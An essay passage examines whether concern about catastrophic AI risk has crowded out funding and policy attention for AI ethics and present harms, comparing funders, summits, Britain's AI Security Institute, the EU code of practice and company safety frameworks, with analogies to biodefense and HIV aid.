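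Shiffman's method compares trends, so it can't show what caused the stagnation in population aid. Birth rates had been falling in much of the world, which made population growth seem less urgent, and American governments disagreed about whether to fund organisations connected with abortion. Aid for family planning might have stagnated even if donors had ignored AIDS.

Grace Lordan, Kam Ki Tang and Fabrizio Carmignani tried to measure the effect in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* (2011). They used a newer set of data on health aid and compared what individual countries received. In outline, such an analysis looks like this:

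Y = b·H + r + t + e

Y is the aid a country receives in one year for another health problem, such as malaria, and H is the aid it receives for HIV. The term r stands for the country's fixed characteristics, t for influences that affect all countries in that year, and e for everything else. If b were −0.1, each extra dollar for HIV would be associated with ten cents less for malaria.

| Type of aid | Did more HIV aid go with less of it? |
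|---|---|
| Malaria | Yes, by an amount the researchers called large and worrying |
| Health sector | Yes |
| Tuberculosis | No |

Tuberculosis may have escaped being crowded out because it is a leading cause of death among people with HIV, so HIV programmes have good reason to treat it too. Malaria has weaker links to HIV. Similarly, in the records of public attention, problems that people connected with COVID-19 gained attention while others lost it.

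Malaria aid was rising fast worldwide in the 2000s, so the malaria result means that it rose less where HIV aid rose more, not that it fell. The method also can't detect any increase in malaria aid that the campaign against AIDS brought to every country equally. Suppose the campaign made donors more generous about health in general and brought every country an extra $5 million for malaria, while countries with large HIV programmes lost $1 million of that. The $5 million would be part of t, and b would reflect only the $1 million loss. Shiffman's growing total is therefore compatible with the displacement that Lordan and her colleagues found within it.

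### Vaccinations and blood tests

More aid for HIV could also harm other health care without reducing anyone's budget. If a foreign HIV programme hires three of a district's ten nurses at better pay, the district still has all its money for vaccines but fewer nurses to give them.

Karen Grépin looked for such effects in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different non-HIV health services in sub-Saharan Africa* (2012). She compared HIV aid with the delivery of other health services in the region between 2003 and 2010. In some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers per person, more HIV aid was associated with fewer childhood vaccinations. But some services for pregnant women, such as prenatal blood tests, seem to have benefited.

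One would expect blood testing to benefit from HIV programmes. To stop mothers from infecting their babies, these programmes have to test pregnant women, and once a clinic has the equipment and someone trained to draw blood, it can also test for other conditions. A vaccination round needs the same nurses but makes little use of an HIV laboratory.

Countries that receive a lot of HIV aid usually have a lot of HIV, which fills hospital beds and kills nurses. In *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (2011), the economists Anne Case and Christina Paxson found that vaccination and care during pregnancy had deteriorated most in the African regions with the heaviest burden of HIV. The gap between those regions and others opened in the mid-1990s, years before most of the aid arrived. The epidemic may therefore account for part of any decline associated with HIV aid. But it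 does not easily explain why vaccinations fell while blood tests rose, or why the losses were worst where staff were scarcest, both of which fit Grépin's account better.

### Growth, shared funders and scarce staff

In both disputes, other work suffered less while the total budget was growing. Biodefense and the disputed bacteriology grants rose together in 2003, and aid for several diseases rose alongside aid for HIV. When NIH's budget stopped growing, the agency's supporters began to compete for money. Government Executive's *National Institutes of Health feels budget squeeze* (2006) quoted Samuel Gandy, an adviser to the Alzheimer's Association: "If the knives are going to come out, now is when it will happen." The squeeze came from the flat total, since the large biodefense budget was by then in its fourth year and hardly growing either.

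A growing total doesn't show that the new money was harmless, because other diseases might otherwise have received some of it. But the administration had set the biodefense money aside for biodefense, and at least some HIV donors gave because of HIV, so other diseases would not have received all of that money.

Money is easy to divert from one problem to another when the same funder pays for both. NIAID could charge part of the cost of the anthrax vaccine to AIDS research because it controlled both budgets. The Department of Defense could not have done this. For the same reason, it matters whether AI safety and AI ethics depend on the same donors. But a shared funder can also spread the benefits, as NIAID did when it used biodefense money for salmonella research. Clinics similarly spread the benefits of HIV funding when they use HIV equipment for other tests.

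Trained staff can be the scarcest resource, because training people takes time even when there is more money. The American Society for Microbiology's *Basic Research on Bacteria*, the report of a workshop held with NIH, discusses researchers' impression that too few people were training in bacterial physiology and genetics. If that was right, extra grants for anthrax would at first mostly have changed what existing bacteriologists studied. Over a decade, the grants could also have brought new people into the field. A poor country with few nurses faces the same delay, and it may lose the nurses it trains to better-paid jobs abroad.

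## Who pays for AI safety and AI ethics

Unlike biodefense and AIDS research at NIAID, AI safety and AI ethics do not share one budget. Their largest donors are mostly different organisations, as Séb Krier's reply to the critics assumes. But a few funders pay for both and could move money from one to the other. The fields could also compete indirectly for graduates, experienced staff and donors who haven't yet chosen a cause.

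### The safety donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

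These totals depend on what counts as safety, as the paper counts did. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety research in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want grants or jobs in the field, puts all of Coefficient's AI safety giving that year at about $400 million.

The same digest lists ten other funders. The largest in 2025 was Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and directed about $60 million. Its 2026 estimate for Longview is $350 million, which is double the total for the first half of the year. All the rows in the digest add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the entries are guesses and some money appears twice, but the field's budget has probably about tripled in a year, and more than half of it comes from one donor.

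Governments and AI companies contribute much smaller sums in public grants. The UK government's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support it. The first round paid for 60 projects in eight countries. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers, and these totals don't include that spending.

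### The foundations concerned with present harms

In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Their priorities included democratic rights, workers and the accountability of AI companies. At least part of this was not new money. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* described the foundations as "already investing" the sum, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also described it as already invested. The announcement came five months after the statement on extinction, but we can't tell from it whether funding for present harms rose or fell in those months. The new grants that Erich Grunewald listed that year are better evidence.

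In October 2025, six of the ten foundations and four others joined a larger coalition, Humanity AI. The coalition promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Much of this money will come through each foundation's own grants. MacArthur, for example, has announced $10 million.

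The coalition also has a pooled fund, which made its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of $500,000 each. The recipients include the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Another $3 million went to a project that will hold public library discussions on how communities can influence AI. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for a further $10 million.

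| Funder | What it pays for | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety (among other causes) | $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025) | On track for over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | About $60 million (2025) | About $350 million (estimate) |
| Alignment Project | AI safety | Over £15 million at launch (2025) | £27 million |
| Ten foundations | Present harms and public uses of AI | Over $200 million (announced 2023) | Six now in Humanity AI |
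| Humanity AI | Social effects of AI | $500 million promised over five years (2025) | $8 million in pooled grants, $10 million on offer |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health, safety, jobs, communities | $7.6 million (2024) | At least $1 billion promised |

If Humanity AI spends its money evenly, it will spend $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to safety in 2026. This comparison is only a rough guide to the relative size of the two fields, because Humanity AI also funds some work on art and education that few people would call AI ethics, and the table omits other funders of ethics.

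The gap is also poor evidence of crowding out. If the foundations had spent $100 million in both 2025 and 2026, Coefficient's growth alone would have cut their share of the combined total from 22% to 9%.

A shift within the coalition may matter more to people who study discrimination. The September call covers education, labour and the arts, three of the coalition's five subjects. Humanity AI had placed automated decisions about credit and lending under security, one of the two subjects the call leaves out. Someone who audits lending software for racial bias therefore has less chance of a grant from this call than someone who studies AI in classrooms. Funders can move money for the social effects of AI away from work on bias without giving any of it to AI safety.

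### Funders that pay for both

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised the largest new budget covering both AI safety and AI ethics. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the foundation would spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on health, jobs, communities and "AI resilience". The AI resilience programme includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, so a grant for research on controlling models could replace one for research on chatbots and teenagers.

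*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that about $250 million of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to AI safety this year. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. Most of that money helps community services, arts groups and local newspapers explore how they might use AI, rather than funding research on present harms.

The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, including just under $2 million for two safety grants, so it can't have diverted much money from AI ethics so far. Any displacement would come from how it divides its new money.

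Coefficient Giving also funds many causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. It tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in one fund as in another. Under this rule, grantmakers who decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought should move money from other funds to AI safety. In a letter, its chief executive acknowledges "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

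In 2026, however, Coefficient Giving also increased its spending on other causes. It raised that year's commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion, though it calls this a one-off increase. AI giving was on course to nearly triple in 2026, only months after the March letter had warned that it might not increase dramatically that year. A budget that can change this much in a year is not fixed, but global health might have received more if nobody at Coefficient had worried about AI.

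If safety crowds out other work at Coefficient, malaria prevention or farm animal welfare is more likely to lose money than AI ethics, which has never been one of its main causes. Coefficient does fund some work on AI's social effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call offering $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Even $30 million is only about 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Judging by the programme's name, the call competes for money most closely with other global health work.

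Coefficient reports that staff time, more than money, limits its work. A large grant usually takes less staff time per dollar than a small one, so a funder short of staff has a reason to prefer a $160 million laboratory to a series of small projects. That could put small ethics groups at a disadvantage even if the funder cared equally about AI safety and AI ethics.

The Ford Foundation, one of the foundations concerned with present harms, approved $200,000 in November 2023 for a working group on AI policy at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The grant covers "near- and long-term harms", so it could take money from work that deals only with present harms. But it is tiny compared with Ford's $16 billion endowment, and people concerned with present harms also benefit from it.

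Direct competition is more likely at national science agencies. The US National Science Foundation started a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon in 2019 and a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, in 2023. *The Alignment Project* lists UKRI, Britain's national research funder, among the backers of the fund it describes. In such arrangements, private donors bring new money into a field, but they may also draw public money towards their own priorities. If an agency matches a donor's contribution, its share may come from another programme.

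The UK AI Security Institute also funds work outside alignment. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting systems such as health care, transport and financial markets from risks that AI introduces. The grants total at most £4 million, about a seventh of the Alignment Project's £27 million.

Companies also fund safety and ethics work from shared budgets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme whose priorities include ethics and privacy as well as oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. If the number of places is fixed, each place given to a privacy researcher is unavailable to someone working on oversight. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, by contrast, adds to an existing fund. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent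 AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would let the fund support more projects without changing how it chose them. OpenAI could still have taken that money from something else.

### Teams that companies broke up

The timing of cuts to ethics teams at technology companies doesn't fit well with some critics' view that the cuts are a sign that interest has moved to catastrophe. Twitter cut its ethics team in November 2022, when its new owner, Elon Musk, dismissed about half the staff. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Both decisions came before the open letter calling for a pause, and Google had fired Gebru more than two years before the letter.

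Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023, after the warnings about extinction. It moved most of the members to generative AI, where it was building new products, rather than to research on catastrophe. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible development.

Safety teams have also suffered. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

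In all these cases, the competing priority seems to have been product development or cost cutting. Companies don't always give their real reasons, but Parmy Olson's explanation is that the ethics teams' findings threatened the business, which doesn't involve concern about extinction either.

One concern can displace another less visibly when a company funds both from a single budget for responsible AI. When a fairness specialist leaves, a manager may replace them with someone who tests whether models can help make weapons. The company would not announce the change, and the number of staff would stay the same. Sorting several years of job advertisements by subject might reveal it.

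### Salaries and graduates

AI safety organisations compete for staff mainly with AI companies, which can pay some safety researchers millions of dollars a year. In response, Coefficient Giving has considered raising its own pay and encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years, partly because Coefficient recommended that it expand.

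Higher pay in safety could hurt ethics organisations without reducing their income. Suppose an ethics institute has $600,000 a year for researchers, enough to employ four at $150,000 each. If it has to spend $200,000 on each to stop them leaving for safety jobs, it can employ only three. Grant records would not show this loss, just as a clinic's funding records would not show that an HIV programme had hired away its nurses.

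How often higher salaries draw people from AI ethics to AI safety depends on who could do either job. A programmer who tests language models for bias could test them for deception instead, so her employer may have to match what safety organisations pay. A sociologist who interviews content moderators has fewer openings in technical safety. Coefficient's statements are good evidence that companies put pressure on pay in safety, but they don't show how many people have left ethics for higher salaries.

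MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received its first $250,000 from Coefficient in 2019, when it was a side project of Stanford students. It now takes groups of around 100 several times a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That is a lot of people entering a small field. Since the programme began as preparation for software engineers, many of its early participants might otherwise have stayed in software.

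MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many of those it rejects could still work in AI ethics. The 80% figure doesn't show what the successful applicants would have done without MATS, which is the relevant L₀. Asking all applicants which other careers they were considering would give a rough answer. It would also help interpret Bristow and colleagues' report that the safety community recruits students more successfully, because recruiting a student who would otherwise have become a games programmer doesn't take anyone away from AI ethics.

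### What new donors would otherwise fund

People in both fields hope to attract donors who have recently become rich from AI. Coefficient expects a wave of new donors. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from sources other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the 2024 amount. Some donors may be choosing between causes for the first time, so advice from an organisation that prioritises safety could affect their giving for decades.

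The gifts AI founders and investors already make suggest what they might otherwise fund. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) lists Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as supporters of research on whether AI could threaten humanity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund AI research on disease. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife, Lori, give computing capacity to universities. Sam Altman of OpenAI contributed $14 million to a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments, which he hoped would show how to support people if AI transforms the economy.

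Of these gifts, Altman's is the closest to a present concern about AI, and it addresses jobs, not bias or surveillance. If donors like these lost interest in extinction risk, medical research might gain more than AI ethics would, since AI ethics often criticises the companies that made them rich. But the list covers only a few prominent people, and less famous employees who are now acquiring large fortunes may have different interests.

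The coalition behind Humanity AI draws on other sources of money. The Ford Foundation, which is 90 years old, focuses on inequality and injustice, so it had reasons to fund work on discriminatory software long before the risk of human extinction from AI was in the news. Safety organisations could divert its money only by persuading its staff or trustees to change their priorities. The "near- and long-term harms" grant is at most a small step towards such a change.

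### Political pressure in the United States

Humanity AI's promise of $500 million does not suggest that foundations in general have pulled back since 2025. Government grants are under greater pressure. In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that it considered out of line with its priorities, naming misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion among the affected subjects. A project on political deepfakes could fall under misinformation, and one on whether hiring software discriminates against Black applicants could fall under diversity, equity and inclusion. Silva and Oduro mentioned this kind of pressure.

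Political pressure explains the loss of AI ethics grants better than competition from AI safety does. The NSF also cancelled grants on diversity and misinformation that had nothing to do with AI, and officials who object to a subject can cut its funding without having another use for the money. The new money for AI safety did not depend on these cuts either, since most of it came from private donors who had decided to spend more.

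The method that Riccaboni and Verginer used for COVID-19 could separate the two explanations. Researchers would compare federal grants for work on discrimination by software with grants for work on housing discrimination, a field that warnings about AI never reached. If both fell by 40% after 2024, politics would be enough to explain the loss. If grants on software fell by 60% and those on housing by 40%, the extra 20 percentage points would need another cause. That could be competition from AI safety or the earlier cuts at companies, which had often supported this research.

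## Which AI problems governments and companies put on their agendas

Donors to AI safety could roughly triple their spending in a year, but the agendas of governments and companies are harder to expand. A two-day summit has a few sessions, a government institute has a fixed remit, and a company's safety framework is a short list of risks. These arenas have little carrying capacity, in Hilgartner and Bosk's sense, so adding one problem often means leaving out another. They are also close to the subject of Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini's complaint, the attention of people who make rules. Warnings about catastrophe should therefore crowd out present harms here, if they do so anywhere.

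When an agenda omits a problem, the reason may be unrelated to concern about catastrophe, such as national security, lobbying or party politics. The agenda also might not exist at all without the warnings about catastrophe.

### Bletchley and its successors

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. Four of the eight round tables on the first day dealt with risks. According to the UK government's summary, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the first three of these covered misuse (such as biological and cyber attacks), unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. Only the fourth covered harms to society, such as election disruption and inequality.

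The organisers had explained this choice beforehand in the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought these were best handled through existing international forums and each country's own policies. They also wanted a small meeting of about 100 people. In the same document they defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms of many kinds, including economic and psychological harm to individuals. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this mismatch between definition and practice.

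Other forums did cover bias. Two days before the summit, the G7 group of rich democracies had published its Hiroshima code of conduct, which asks AI developers to address harmful bias and threats to privacy. But CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, that did not belong to the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development or the Global Partnership on AI. At home, the British government pointed to its white paper on AI regulation, which relied on existing regulators instead of proposing a new law.

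Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit as the prime minister's representative, answered questions from MPs a week later. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he agreed that bias is a safety risk and rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. He explained the summit's focus by saying that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and that nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He also argued that governments, unlike companies, had the knowledge to test for the worst cyber and biological threats. So concern about catastrophe did shape the agenda, along with a concern for national security that is hard to separate from it.

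Participants brought up present harms anyway. The round table on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used the other side's term for AI's known risks, calling them "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The round table on national policy concluded that governments should address existing as well as emerging risks. In its summary as chair of the summit, the UK government recorded a substantive discussion of present harms but used the phrase "particularly pressing" only for misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability.

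The results were uneven, as the agenda had been. Clifford told the MPs that nine leading AI companies had agreed to let a group of governments test new models before release "for the most extreme risks". He mentioned no similar agreement on testing for discrimination.

This is the clearest case in which present harms got a minor place because of fear of catastrophe, but it is less clear that work on them lost anything. Without that fear, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, would probably have called no summit at all, rather than one on bias, in which case L₀, the number of round tables that present harms would have had, is zero. The summit crowded out work on present harms only if it used something that would otherwise have gone to that work, such as the time of officials working on discrimination, and Clifford's evidence doesn't show whether it did.

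The summit also resulted in a report on the state of the science, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, agreed to lead. The process began with frontier risks, but the full version, published in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy and the environment, as *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) points out. This gave people working on present harms an official document to cite.

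Extreme risks dominated the sessions on risk at Bletchley, but at later summits in France and India they shared a single theme with other questions of trust. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, safety came mainly under trust, one of five themes. The others were work, AI in the public interest, innovation and culture, and global governance. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes at India's AI Impact Summit a year later, and most of the others concerned skills, inclusion, access to resources and economic development.

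Industrial policy explains this change better than concern about present harms does. People who fear extinction might say that present harms drew attention away from it, and some present concerns did gain attention in Paris, where work had its own theme and the summit's declaration stressed human rights. But the most prominent attack on safety there came from JD Vance, the American vice-president, who was not trying to draw attention to bias instead. He told the audience that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. The hosts wanted investment, and India also wanted poorer countries to share in the technology.

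### The renaming of Britain's institute

Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute shortly before the Bletchley summit. According to Computer Weekly, he said it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The next government did not keep that promise.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wrote in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects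 of AI, told The Independent that the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that this work had never centred on bias and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly.

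If Kyle was right about the past, the institute lost little actual research on bias. But critics lost Sunak's commitment, which they could have used to demand such research. Kyle gave no figures for staff or spending on bias, either at the institute or in the other programmes, so his account doesn't show whether the department made up for the loss.

Two features of the new remit don't fit the idea that fear of extinction pushed bias out. The remit dropped bias but added other present harms, such as fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and the institute set up a new team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The announcement also did not list loss of control, the risk most closely associated with warnings of extinction, among the institute's priorities. Kyle raised it only in his later statement and in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, as a possibility that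 Britain could not safely ignore.

Security and economic policy better explain the renaming. In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that AI's capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. On the day of the renaming, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The AI Now Institute interpreted the renaming as a turn towards defence in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* (2025). According to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, Britain had refused that week to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and ethical AI, saying that it lacked "practical clarity".

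American politics may also have mattered. The Trump administration was moving away from safety as a goal, and American conservatives often describe efforts against bias and misinformation as censorship. That would explain why a British press release paired bias with freedom of speech, though Kyle never gave this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the word "safety" had become unwelcome in Washington, which would also explain the new name.

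Concern about catastrophe may still have contributed indirectly. It had led the government to build an institute whose staff knew about weapons and cyber attacks. When ministers wanted a security body, they already had one that was nearly ready. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the rules. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups helped draft the code, and one of their main disputes was over which risks companies would have to assess.

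The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed six systemic risks, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025). By the third draft, in March 2025, only four risks were compulsory. Discrimination had moved to an optional list, along with privacy, child sexual abuse material, threats to democracy and harm to the environment. The final text of July 2025, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), partly reversed these changes.

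| Risk | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Compulsory | Always treated as systemic |
| Cyber attacks | Compulsory | Always treated as systemic |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Always treated as systemic |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Always treated as systemic |
| Discrimination, privacy and other rights | Optional | Company must consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |

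The final code still distinguishes between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it because, in their view, it no longer does. A company must list possible risks, taking account of non-discrimination and privacy, and then work out which of them are systemic for its model. If it concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it has no further duty under the code to analyse or reduce it. It can't conclude this about the other four risks, which always count as systemic. For each of those four, it must also define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, whereas for other risks it may use a different kind of test if levels are unsuitable.

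The drafters had a legal reason for the short list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the drafters took this to mean that those capabilities must cause the risk. Discrimination doesn't qualify under that reading, because a weak model can be as biased as a strong one, while only a very capable model could be much help in designing a biological weapon.

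Negotiators of the Act objected to this reading in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner responsible. They argued that a model's reach can make a risk systemic. On their view, a slightly biased model that a million employers use may be a systemic risk even if its capabilities are unremarkable. They could also point out that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

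Critics of the third draft mostly blamed business. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, two of whom took part in the drafting, thought the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They reported that a workshop participant had justified lighter requirements as a way to keep Europe from missing out on AI innovation. Torchio and Goodger describe strong opposition from industry, which had privileged access to meetings, and attempts by American officials to influence the code.

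Lobbying explains why companies got a shorter list, but not why these four risks stayed on it. A company that only wanted less work would have been happy to drop the risk of losing control of AI too. The most likely explanation is that the four had become standard among people who study extreme risks, and the largest companies were already testing for most of them. So lobbying may be why some risks were cut, and concern about catastrophe may have influenced which ones. If so, present harms lost a place on the list partly because of that concern, at least for a few months.

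The campaign to restore them had some effect. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights but that companies had obtained important concessions (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). The code is only one part of the Act, which has separate rules for the use of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. A risk missing from the code may still fall under those rules, but they apply to particular uses, not to the underlying model.

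### Company safety frameworks

The four risks in the European code closely resemble those in the frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. A typical framework names a few dangerous capabilities and sets a threshold for each. When tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model.

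Silva and Oduro, whose counts of conference papers showed safety overtaking ethics, also discuss these frameworks. Most of them focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and have no trigger for discrimination. A model that gave Black users worse answers about housing or jobs would not set off any safeguards under such a framework.

They note two exceptions. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a compulsory review by an ethics committee. Cohere covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. This fits the views of its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who had dismissed debates about extinction. The NVIDIA example is more informative because it shows that a company can include discrimination and catastrophic risks in the same document.

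A framework has no fixed length, unlike a summit, so a company can add a fifth risk to a list of four by writing another paragraph. The scarce resource may instead be testing time before a release, or the company's willingness to bind itself. A commitment to stop when a model discriminates would be awkward for a business because every model shows some bias, so the company would have to say publicly how much it accepts. A promise to stop at a dangerous capability that its models do not yet have is easier to make because it doesn't restrict the company at first.

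The thresholds also suit some dangers better than others. A model may become useful for making a weapon as it grows more capable, and the company wants to notice before releasing the model. Bias doesn't usually appear at a certain level of capability, which is a reason to measure it differently, though a company could still refuse to release a model that fails a fairness test.

Despite this omission, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have published results of bias tests in the reports that accompany their models. But a poor result in such a report doesn't oblige them to do anything, whereas crossing a threshold does. Silva and Oduro think the omission also affects research, because frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and the available tests influence which research gets funded. They don't show this happening for any particular test or grant.

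Here too, companies would probably have written no frameworks at all without concern about extreme risks. They had not previously promised to stop releasing models that discriminate, so the concern did not remove an existing safeguard against bias. It could do harm if governments treated the frameworks as a complete account of what companies owe the public, and the European drafts show that this is a realistic worry.

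### Laws with room for both

Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave present harms much more space than the summit did. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told federal agencies to deal with everyday problems like discrimination and loss of privacy. Even Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive, which is great to see".

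An executive order has no length limit, and different agencies carry out its different parts. The Department of Labor can keep working on automated hiring while the Department of Energy assesses nuclear risks. Agencies have limited staff, but that limit is much looser than the limit on sessions in a day.

In the 2023 order, one concern may even have helped the other. A year earlier, before the open letters and ChatGPT, the White House had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with discrimination and privacy but was not binding. The order gave agencies instructions on the same subjects. Warnings of catastrophe may have helped make AI important enough for a presidential order, which then also covered present harms. ChatGPT could have had that effect by itself, so the sequence is only suggestive.

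Donald Trump revoked the order for partisan reasons on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This removed the provisions on extreme risks along with those on discrimination, so in this case the two concerns had a common opponent.

Between June and November 2023, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns. These bills show that talk of extinction had not taken over their agenda. But introducing a bill is easy and uses little of the scarce time for debates and votes, and Congress passed hardly any legislation on either kind of risk that year.

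A state legislature that passes hundreds of laws a year is a better test of whether one AI problem crowds out another. Gizmodo and CBS News reported that in September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on frontier AI and a ban on firing workers based solely on an AI system's decision. The frontier bills did not keep the state from regulating everyday uses of AI.

In autumn 2025, Newsom signed a law on the safety of frontier models and vetoed a bill that would have restricted automated decisions about firing and discipline. Those two decisions are weak evidence that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about workers' rights. Newsom objected that the workplace bill was too broad, which he could have done whether or not a frontier bill was on his desk. A year later, he signed bills of both kinds.
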